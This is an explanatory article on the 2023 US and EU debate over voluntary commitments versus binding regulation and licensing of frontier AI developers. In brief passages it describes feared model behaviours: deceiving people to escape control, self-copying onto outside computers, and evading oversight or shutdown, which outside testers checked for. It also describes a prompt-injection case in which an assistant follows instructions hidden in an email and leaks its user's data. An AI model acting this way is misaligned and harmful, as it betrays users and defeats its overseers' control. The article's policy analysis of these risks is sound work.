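# Self-regulation or binding oversight of frontier AI developers: the US and EU debate of 2023

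## The choice in 2023 between company promises and binding law

In 2023 the United States and the European Union had to decide how to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and check their own compliance. Under binding law, a legislature or regulator sets the duties, and a public authority can punish companies that ignore them. The United States relied mainly on promises that the White House arranged with the companies, while the EU was already negotiating a statute, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. People on both sides of the argument cited the government across the Atlantic as an example of doing too little or too much.

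### Frontier models

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. It usually starts by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This training gives it abilities in translation, programming, question answering and much else, and a single model can support thousands of products. Frontier AI means the most capable of these general-purpose models at a given time, which may have capabilities dangerous to public safety. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, gives examples of the feared dangers: a model could help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, give attackers unprecedented hacking ability, or deceive people in order to escape their control.

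"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" did not attribute capabilities that could severely threaten public safety to the models then on the market, but it considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might have them. Regulators would therefore need a way to identify such models before anyone had tested them. One option was a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The paper mentioned 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than any developer had yet used to train one model. It also conceded that its definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for regulators to use.

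Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why frontier AI models are hard to regulate. New abilities can emerge after release, as when users discovered that a model solves problems better if they ask it to reason step by step. Users also find ways around developers' safeguards. Finally, copies of a model can spread. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its model LLaMa, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Rules that apply only to sensitive uses of AI, such as in a power plant or a police force, may therefore take effect too late.

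### The events that opened the debate

ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, brought foundation models to the general public. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) reports that it had 100 million active users within its first months. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on this quickly. They also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm. Their disagreement with OpenAI was partly about timing. OpenAI had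 written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that the point had come.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a much shorter text on 30 May. It is one sentence, which the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces: reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement contains no policy, so a chief executive who preferred self-regulation could sign it, even though legislators could also use it to argue for binding law.

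### Forms of oversight

Several arrangements fall between leaving a company alone and forbidding it to act without permission. The list below runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | The company | The company, or an outsider it invites | Reputation |
| Promise brokered by government | Company and government, by negotiation | Mostly the company; journalists and researchers from outside | Reputation and official goodwill |
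| Code backed by law (co-regulation) | The legislature sets the duty; industry helps draft the code | A public authority | A fine for failing in the duty |
| Mandatory reporting | The legislature or a regulator | A regulator, from the reports and sometimes by audit | A penalty for silence or a false report |
| Mandatory testing | The legislature, a regulator or a standards body | The company, an outside tester or a government laboratory | A fine, or a bar on release |
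| Licence | A regulator, under powers from the legislature | The regulator, before training or release | Refusal or loss of the licence |

A company's own policy on dangerous models is often a safety framework, a published document that states which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. The developer can rewrite it at any time. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often arranged by a government, like those the White House obtained in July 2023. Government involvement makes it politically harder to back out. The commitment carries no legal penalty of its own, but an American company that misleads its customers may still violate the general law against deceptive business practices.

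Under co-regulation, the law sets a duty, and a code that industry helps to draft describes how to meet it. This is how the EU now regulates general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for what people in 2023 called foundation models. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) explains that a company may sign the code or show by other means that it meets its duties. The duties are binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine a company that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

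Mandatory reporting gives a regulator information but does not otherwise restrict the company. A firm that truthfully reports a serious danger has complied, even if it does nothing about it. Publicly traded American companies file annual and quarterly financial reports under a rule of this kind, based on a 1934 law. Mandatory testing goes further because the company must look for dangers. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities or faults, and it often includes red-teaming, in which people try to make the model do harm or fail. Unless the law also sets a passing mark, a company can fail the tests and still comply. Legislators in 2023 had little to put in a testing law. Anderljung and colleagues found no robust and comprehensive set of tests for the capabilities that worried them.

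Licensing requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it trains or releases a covered model, much as a drug maker must show test results before it can sell a medicine. A regulator that relies on fines acts after a breach. Several people proposed licensing for frontier developers in 2023.

The ranking is rough because legal force and outside checking do not always go together. A company may invite an independent auditor under a voluntary scheme, and a law may let companies check themselves, as the EU's first draft did for most of the systems it classed as high-risk.

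### The starting point in the United States

The United States had no statute that placed duties specifically on AI developers. Agencies used older laws where they applied. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue deceptive claims about an AI product, and the Food and Drug Administration reviewed medical devices that contained AI. No agency was responsible for examining general-purpose models before their release.

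In a 2020 law, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, to write a framework of guidance for managing the risks of AI. NIST worked on it for 18 months, received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, and released it for voluntary use on 26 January 2023.

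NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation first assigns responsibilities and sets policies. It then works out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there, assesses and tracks those risks, and decides which to act on. The framework is meant for any sector and any use of AI, and it sets no limit that a system must stay under. NIST left risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear, to existing laws and sector rules, or to the organisation itself where there were none. Hardly any such laws or rules covered frontier models, so two developers could follow every step, reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model, and both be in line with the framework. NIST also acknowledged that there was little agreement on how to measure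 AI risk, and warned that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use.

### The starting point in the European Union

The European Commission, the executive body that drafts EU laws, had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, so the EU already had a bill by 2023. The Commission had considered options ranging from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

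The bill sorted AI systems by use into four risk tiers, which determined how strict their duties were. The Commission wanted to ban uses with an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, in which a government rates people's trustworthiness by their behaviour. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the bill, gives exam-scoring software as an example of high risk, because a score may determine someone's access to education and a career. The provider of such a system would have to manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible, and meet requirements for accuracy and security. Chatbots belonged to the limited-risk tier, and their makers had to do little more than tell users they were dealing with a machine, as eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. Spam filters, in the minimal-risk tier, carried no new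 duties. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, according to Silicon Republic's *EU unveils game plan to rein in ‘high-risk’ AI*.

This was binding law, but it left much of the checking to companies. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems would assess their own compliance before sale, but remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, needed an outside assessor. The European Commission justified self-assessment on the grounds that the field was moving fast and expertise in auditing AI was still scarce. In its public consultation, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, had favoured self-assessment before sale and enforcement by the authorities afterwards. The Commission estimated that each member state might need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for that later enforcement.

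A system's tier depended on its "intended purpose", which the provider described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well for a product with one job. Uuk contrasts a system that screens job applicants, which carries strict duties, with a spam filter, which carries none. A foundation model can do both jobs, and its developer need not have either in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) described such systems as having many possible uses, "both intended and unintended by the developers". Users of a chatbot built on a foundation model would have to be told that it was a machine, but the model itself had no tier because it had no fixed use.

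A year before ChatGPT appeared, the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states negotiate, was already considering how the AI Act should treat general purpose AI. In a compromise text of 29 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Council's presidency added a provision that general purpose AI systems have no intended purpose. Under this text, placing one on the market would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

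Helberger and Diakopoulos saw no good way to fit such systems into the Act's existing risk tiers. If the duties began only when a customer put the model to a high-risk use, any bias or privacy violation in the model or its training data might already have passed into many products. If the mere possibility of a high-risk use were enough, every such model would count as high-risk, and the law would over-regulate. They proposed a separate category of "general risk", and EU legislators later wrote separate duties for these models into the Act.

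### The arguments on each side

The first argument for self-regulation is speed. The Commission's bill was nineteen months old when ChatGPT appeared, and it made no provision for the model underneath it. A company can revise its own policy in weeks. Companies also know their models best and have the staff and computers to test them, while a regulator without experts must rely on what the firms tell it. That reliance invites regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to serve themselves. Self-regulation is also more flexible. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would prove useful, and a statute might have fixed poor ones in place. Anderljung and colleagues favoured government intervention, but they accepted that acting too early could lock in poor rules and that heavy rules might hold back safety research. As for speed, legislators could still amend the bill. Uuk, who works for the Future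 of Life Institute and helped to shape the Act's later provisions on these models, recalls that the institute and others warned of the gap in August 2021 and that legislators closed it before they finished the law. The strongest evidence for self-regulation would be a record of companies tightening their promises as models improve, and keeping them when doing so is expensive.

The case for law starts from a conflict of interest. A developer that finds a dangerous capability shortly before a launch has to weigh public safety against its own revenue, and much of the harm might fall on people who never bought the product. The Future of Life Institute argued in its letter that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Competition worsens the conflict because a careful company that delays a release loses ground to a careless one, so even a well-meaning developer may want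 a rule that also binds its rivals. Without a penalty, a company is most likely to break a promise when doing so is most profitable. Helberger and Diakopoulos had an example of private rule-making in OpenAI, which drew up its own list of "greater risk" uses, including healthcare, finance and news, and put extra obligations on customers in those fields. Nothing in the draft Act required such terms to be fair. Even if promises are weak, supporters of law still have to show that a regulator would have the skill and the will to enforce it, and that big firms could not use the cost of compliance to shut out small ones. Some of the support for law came from inside the industry. The white paper that judged self-regulation insufficient had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and in a summary of it, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion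 of a bias towards the companies "healthy".

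## The proposal to license frontier developers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress on 16 May 2023 to require companies like his to obtain a licence for their most capable models. He testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records their exchanges with the senators. Dick Durbin, the committee's chairman, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

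### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would adopt if they ruled for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI developers to the builders of nuclear power plants, who need a licence from a federal commission. Altman agreed that a developer who broke the rules should risk being put out of business.

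Altman wanted licences for later systems, as the industry moved towards artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), not for the models then on sale. When Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without creating a licensing agency, he agreed.

Marcus modeled his proposal on drug approval. Before offering a system to a hundred million people, a company would have to give qualified outside scientists a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. He would have left research alone and allowed releases to a million or even ten million people, so that problems could surface while they were still small. His agency would also monitor products after release and could recall them. He cited Auto-GPT, a program that let language models run code and use the internet, as an example of why this was needed.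 Outside programmers wrote it a few weeks after OpenAI released plug-ins for ChatGPT, so nobody reviewing ChatGPT before its launch could have examined it.

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". The law would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to assess how such uses affected the public, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. She thought the EU's bill followed the same idea. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she did not think so, because regulators already had authority in their own fields. She conceded that some of these tools might need a licence. Later, when Senator Cory Booker questioned her, she also accepted that a specialised agency might be necessary.

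Hirono doubted that a law could separate the uses so neatly. A person can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud.

### The case for control before release

Anderljung and colleagues published a longer justification in July 2023. They group the difficulties of regulating frontier models into three categories: unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

Unexpected capabilities make any round of testing incomplete. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared abruptly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Even without them, a foundation model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

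Deployment safety is the problem of keeping a released model from doing harm. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email may follow them and send out its user's private data. Developers also can't just remove every ability that someone might abuse, because many of those abilities have legitimate uses. A model that can write a company's internal announcements can also write propaganda, and the developer usually cannot tell which one a customer wants.

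Proliferation is dangerous because many more people can misuse a leading model than can build one. Training such a model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished copy costs far less. Researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to fine-tune (further train) Meta's LLaMa in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, though their copy fell short of the original. Thieves could also take a model before its developer releases it, and a law that applies only from release would then come too late.

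The white paper proposes three building blocks for regulation. Experts, companies and consumer representatives would write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would get information about development through registration, compulsory reports and whistleblower protection. Finally, a mechanism would ensure that companies comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification, to an authority that can fine offenders, to licensing.

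Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step. Companies can try out safety practices that later become standards, and voluntary schemes can train the auditors a regulator will need. They expect it to fall short because outsiders may bear the harms of innovation, which is also much of the case for law. Voluntary disclosure also gives a regulator only the information firms choose to share, and certificates cannot deter misconduct as fines do. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint published nine days after the hearing, adds that some developers will be ill-intentioned or ill-equipped, even if the leading American firms are careful. These predictions were based on incentives rather than a record of broken promises by frontier developers.

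The white paper also limited its support for licensing to the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

### How a licence would work

Microsoft endorsed Altman's call in its blueprint. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a one-page outline for a law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Together, the blueprint, the framework and the white paper describe most of the steps from applying for a license to having it withdrawn, though they differ on several.

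A regulator first has to decide which models need a licence. Altman told the senators that a compute threshold would be easiest, but that he would prefer to list capabilities, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Microsoft proposed starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities, since better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less computation. The two senators' framework was broader. It named GPT-4 as an example of a covered model, although Altman had said that existing models did not need licensing. It also covered models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, regardless of how little computation had gone into them.

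Developers could need a licence before training a model (a development licence) or before releasing it widely (a deployment licence). Anderljung and colleagues regard deployment licences as more familiar but give several reasons for adding development licences. A model can leak during development, its makers may already be using it internally or testing it on paid workers, and some models may never go on sale because the company uses them to develop other products. Microsoft wanted licences for both training and deployment. It also wanted to license the datacentres in which companies test or run these models. Datacentre operators would have to protect the models from theft, know which customers were using them in sensitive cases, and possibly report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Such reports could alert a regulator to a developer that had not applied for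 a licence.

The applicant would then have to show that it works safely. Under the white paper, an applicant for a development licence might have to prove that it can protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before a training run. Microsoft's list includes advance notice of large training runs, a search for dangerous capabilities, and several checkpoints along the way. The senators' outline would have made a licence depend on having programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents, but it set no test result that the model had to achieve. Altman had asked for tests that a model must pass.

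The developer would do most of the testing, and outsiders would check its work. Anderljung and colleagues would have the developer test the model during and after training for dangerous capabilities and controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. External testers would need enough time, money and access to the model, because a shallow audit could falsely reassure people. Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the regulator itself could audit a company that applied for a licence.

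A public body would make the decision. Microsoft and the two senators wanted a new agency, while the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues left open which agency should be responsible. The white paper explained in more detail than the other two proposals how a test result might lead to a decision. It outlined four outcomes, with a hypothetical model for each.

| Assessed risk to public safety | Imaginary model | Rule for release |
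|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person, without new insights | Limits on who may receive the weights; close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on users, banned uses, limits on fine-tuning |
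| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that designs pathogens able to cause a pandemic and orders their manufacture | No release; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

Supervision would continue after release. The white paper suggests a lighter risk assessment about every three months and before each large update. If the assessed risk rose, the developer would tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. The senators wanted a public database where researchers and consumers could look up serious incidents.

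Withdrawing the licence is the final sanction. It would stop a company from selling access to a model on its own servers, but it could not retrieve weights that others had already downloaded.

### Capture by the applicants

The companies that asked for licences were among those best able to afford them. At the hearing, Marcus warned of an agency that only appears to act while its paperwork keeps small competitors out. Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and said this had been America's experience for a hundred years. Altman acknowledged the danger to smaller firms and told the senators that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

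The safety rules in Microsoft's blueprint also matched its commercial interests. Microsoft, a large datacentre operator, proposed that covered models should run only in licensed datacentres. It also offered its expertise to help governments decide which models to cover and what applicants should prove. Microsoft anticipated the objection, writing that developers could choose from several licensed suppliers or build their own facilities if they met the standards. But a start-up would still have to pay for a compliant datacentre or rent from a licensed operator that might also be its competitor.

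Supporters of licensing proposed designing the regulator to resist capture. Anderljung and colleagues suggest consulting a wide range of interest groups, seeking independent expertise, moving officials between posts, and making them wait before taking a job with a company they regulated. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have held the regulator's staff to strict conflict-of-interest rules.

In May Hawley suggested a different remedy, asking why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies for the harm their products cause, since fear of an enormous judgment would make the companies careful without inspectors. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance when someone spreads billions of pieces of misinformation. By September Hawley had put his name to a plan that included both an oversight body and a right for injured people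 to sue, so that victims could still take companies to court if the regulator became too friendly with them.

The companies may have asked for licences because they feared reckless rivals or because they wanted fewer rivals, so the request is weak evidence of their motives. A company's attitude to detailed rules is better evidence. Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they support rules in general and then oppose every specific rule, although he thought these witnesses were sincere. OpenAI lobbied in Brussels over the duties in the EU's bill.

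### Open models and small developers

*Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation*, a researcher's blog post from March 2024, argues that prior approval would be a heavier burden than almost any other industry bears. It credits most of the recent progress in AI safety to open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run, study and change the model. It concludes that regulation should favour new companies over established ones. The claim about safety progress is one researcher's impression and is not based on a count, but supporters of licensing accept part of the point. Anderljung and colleagues write that open models make AI cheaper and let academics examine large models they could not afford to train, which helps the public hold developers to account.

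The usual reply is that small developers would never need a licence. Altman wanted to exempt start-ups, independent researchers and the open-source community, and Microsoft wanted to cover only a small number of very advanced models. For firms that do have to apply, the white paper suggests subsidies towards compliance costs. The strength of this reply depends on where regulators set the threshold in later years. As algorithms improve, a smaller training run can produce a model that once required a huge one. If a regulator keeps the compute threshold fixed, it will miss some dangerous models, but lowering the threshold will bring in the small developers Altman wanted to exempt.

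Open models above the threshold would still need a licence. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add safeguards, refuse a customer or switch the model off, and a licence can require it to do so. Once other people have copies, the developer can no longer meet such conditions. Anderljung and colleagues accept that the most capable models might therefore have to stay closed until their developers can show that release is safe. They compare this with how security researchers keep a newly found software flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. The analogy is imperfect, because that secrecy ends when the repair is ready. Nobody can say when, or whether, a dangerous model will become safe to publish, so licensing could amount to a ban on powerful open models.

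### Tests and the people to run them

A licensing authority needs grounds for approving or rejecting an application. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways to regulate AI. It considered whether each was technically feasible, whether a government could administer it, and whether it would reduce the harm that had prompted it. It found that researchers had no agreed standard for measuring properties such as catastrophic risk. A regulator would also have trouble listing the models that fall under the law, because users can strengthen a model after its release by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts or connecting it to other software. A model that was below the threshold when assessed might therefore exceed it some months later.

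The proposals that Guha and colleagues collected differed in which models they would cover. Some would have applied to any model more advanced than GPT-4, some would have used a compute threshold, and one would have used a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college admission test. A high SAT score may indicate general ability, but it does not show whether a model can help make a weapon.

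By 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. Microsoft's blueprint cites the center's conclusion that neither model was capable enough to do so. Finding this ability in a model would be good grounds for refusing a licence, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Anderljung and colleagues describe drawing out a new model's abilities as something of an art, so better testers might have found more.

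Microsoft proposed to begin with compute, which can determine who has to apply but gives the regulator no basis for granting or refusing the application. The white paper proposes developing the tests first and introducing strict enforcement once they are good enough. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a shorter policy brief from the same research project as the study by Guha and colleagues, estimated that setting up an agency, criteria and standards for evaluation would take "months, if not years". This is an argument against a licensing law that has to work immediately, but also a reason to begin preparing early if governments expect to need one.

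The agency would need people who understood the models, and most such people worked for the companies. Blumenthal, who had been attorney general of Connecticut for twenty years, was sceptical of new agencies that lack money and scientific expertise, and he told the witnesses that the companies "will run circles around 'em". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman said he loved his current job.

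Food labelling shows what can happen when a government requires information that it cannot check. Guha and colleagues recount that the two American agencies responsible for food had stopped randomly sampling products by the mid-1990s. Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. Checking the compulsory labels was therefore close to self-regulation. An AI regulator that only read developers' own test reports would be in much the same position.

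Marcus thought a dedicated agency was the remedy, because there are many risks and the field moves too fast for officials who deal with AI only occasionally. Anderljung and colleagues want governments to recruit experts. They mention TechCongress, a programme that places engineers and computer scientists as advisers to members of Congress, but consider it too small for the task. Microsoft's offer to share its knowledge would give the regulator expertise sooner, but would also make it depend on a licence applicant.

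### Dangers in the model or in its use

Guha and colleagues also ask whether a licence would have the right target. They recall that in 2010, when a scientist announced the first life form built with the help of a computer, commentators feared that amateurs would make new germs at home, but the feared attacks did not follow. A similar alarm arose in 2023 after an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explained how to produce them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argue that if the information is available anyway, a government might achieve more by controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials.

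Supporters of licensing accept the principle. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm, and they too want companies that make DNA to screen their orders. The two sides disagree about how much help a model gives. The comparison with Wikipedia is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 had added little to what a curious amateur could already find, but it could not settle the question for later models, the ones that Altman and the white paper proposed to license.

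Montgomery's proposal to regulate uses also has limits. Regulators can already tell hospitals and banks how to use AI, but a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack has no such regulator and will ignore any rule about permitted uses. In that case, the developer may be the only company the law can reach. Rules on uses are better suited to harms such as unfair lending, where the same model may be harmless in one business and discriminatory in another, and no test before release could find the problem.

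A legislature can regulate both the applications of AI and the models themselves, as Microsoft proposed. Under its plan, existing law would govern applications, so a bank using AI to decide on mortgages would still be bound by the ban on discrimination, while the most powerful models and their datacentres would need licences. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework also combined the two approaches, covering general-purpose models as well as systems in high-risk uses, but each additional system it covered would need an examiner.

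### The proposal in Congress

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). On 12 September, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Microsoft endorsed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body and said the plan struck "a sensible balance" between protecting the public and encouraging innovation. The company had moved from general support for Altman's idea to support for a particular outline in Congress, though the outline still left the hardest details undecided.

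Licensing appeared to have public support. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans favoured a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that found 70% support. The difficult part was turning a page of principles into a statute. Congress would have had to define the covered models, choose the tests and fund the agency. It would also have had to expect lawsuits, since developers could invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech to challenge a ban on releasing a model. A year after the announcement, the entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted.

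Later bills in Congress moved away from a general licence. Senate bills in 2025 and 2026 proposed government testing before release. In the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), the draft would require frontier developers to report to the government and undergo third-party audits, and they could face civil penalties if they failed in their main duties. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

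In July the two representatives introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and issue transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Altman had asked for independent audits in 2023, as well as the licence. An audit can expose a dangerous model, but requiring one does not by itself give the government power to stop a release.

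The White House had meanwhile ruled out licensing under its own authority. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for frontier developers to share their models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, the order forbids interpreting it as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance before release. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

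## The White House commitments of July 2023 and the accord of 2026

In July 2023, while senators were discussing licences, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September, the day Microsoft endorsed the Blumenthal-Hawley plan. Apple followed in July 2024, after presenting its Apple Intelligence features.

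The signatories made nearly identical promises, although they were in quite different businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, Nvidia mainly sells chips, Palantir sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI prepares training data for other developers.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the July commitments. The table below lists each commitment with the wording that limits it.

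| Commitment | What the companies promised | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts test for help with weapons and hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying, and bias | Each company designs its own tests, and no result bars a release |
| 2. Information sharing | Join a forum that develops shared safety standards and can pass on news of dangers | The companies only "work toward" sharing with one another and with governments |
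| 3. Security of weights | Restrict access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats, and store the weights securely | It covers unreleased weights, so a company may still publish a model |
| 4. Outside reports of faults | Offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find weaknesses | No deadline for repairing what they find |
| 5. Marking AI content | Watermark AI-made sound and images or attach data on their origin, and provide a tool to recognise them | Text is not included, nor are the standard voices of AI assistants |
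| 6. Public reports | Publish the abilities, limits, safety tests and social effects of each significant new model | Results on dangerous capabilities appear only as far as disclosure is responsible |
| 7. Research on social risks | Support safety research, privacy, the protection of children, and trust and safety teams | The companies "commit generally" to these aims |
| 8. Large social problems | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students and workers benefit from AI | No sum of money or target |

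Outsiders can easily check a few of these promises, for example by seeing whether a company pays people for reporting faults in its models. The seventh and eighth commitments are so broad that a large technology company could hardly avoid doing something that fits them.

The red-teaming promise came closest to the pre-release testing that Altman and Marcus had asked for in the Senate, but it was much weaker. The companies agreed to develop a testing programme for major public releases, without committing to hold back a model that performed badly. The text described model testing as an unsettled science in which "more work remains to be done".

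The introduction also set a stricter standard than the commitments that followed it. The White House wrote there that companies had a duty to make sure products were safe before release, which meant assessing the risks and making the results public. But the sixth commitment allowed a company to withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helps make a weapon could help someone make one. The companies did not, however, promise to show the withheld results to anyone else, such as a government laboratory.

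### The models covered

In the July version, the commitments about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore did not cover any product then on sale. The text also did not make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant the release date, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have a model covered by them.

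The White House changed this wording for the September signatories. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the new version compared each model with the signatory's own best model to date. A firm such as Cohere or IBM now had to apply the commitments to its next advance, even if the new model was much less capable than GPT-4. Neither version specified how to measure overall power, such as by a compute threshold, so each company could judge for itself whether a new model qualified.

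The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments were separate from it and, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid them. Congress has not passed a law to replace them. The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company might argue that the EU's rules for general-purpose models have already released it from the commitments.

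### The case for promises first

In the July text, Joe Biden's administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. Its main argument for the commitments was that the companies could begin at once, while a bill would need months or years to get through Congress.

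In September the White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" and announced that it was preparing an executive order. It had discussed them with 20 other governments, including those of Japan, Germany, Kenya and Brazil, and hoped for an international code of conduct. The commitments could thus serve as a first draft for rules in other countries. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary schemes also let companies follow one practice across countries whose laws differ.

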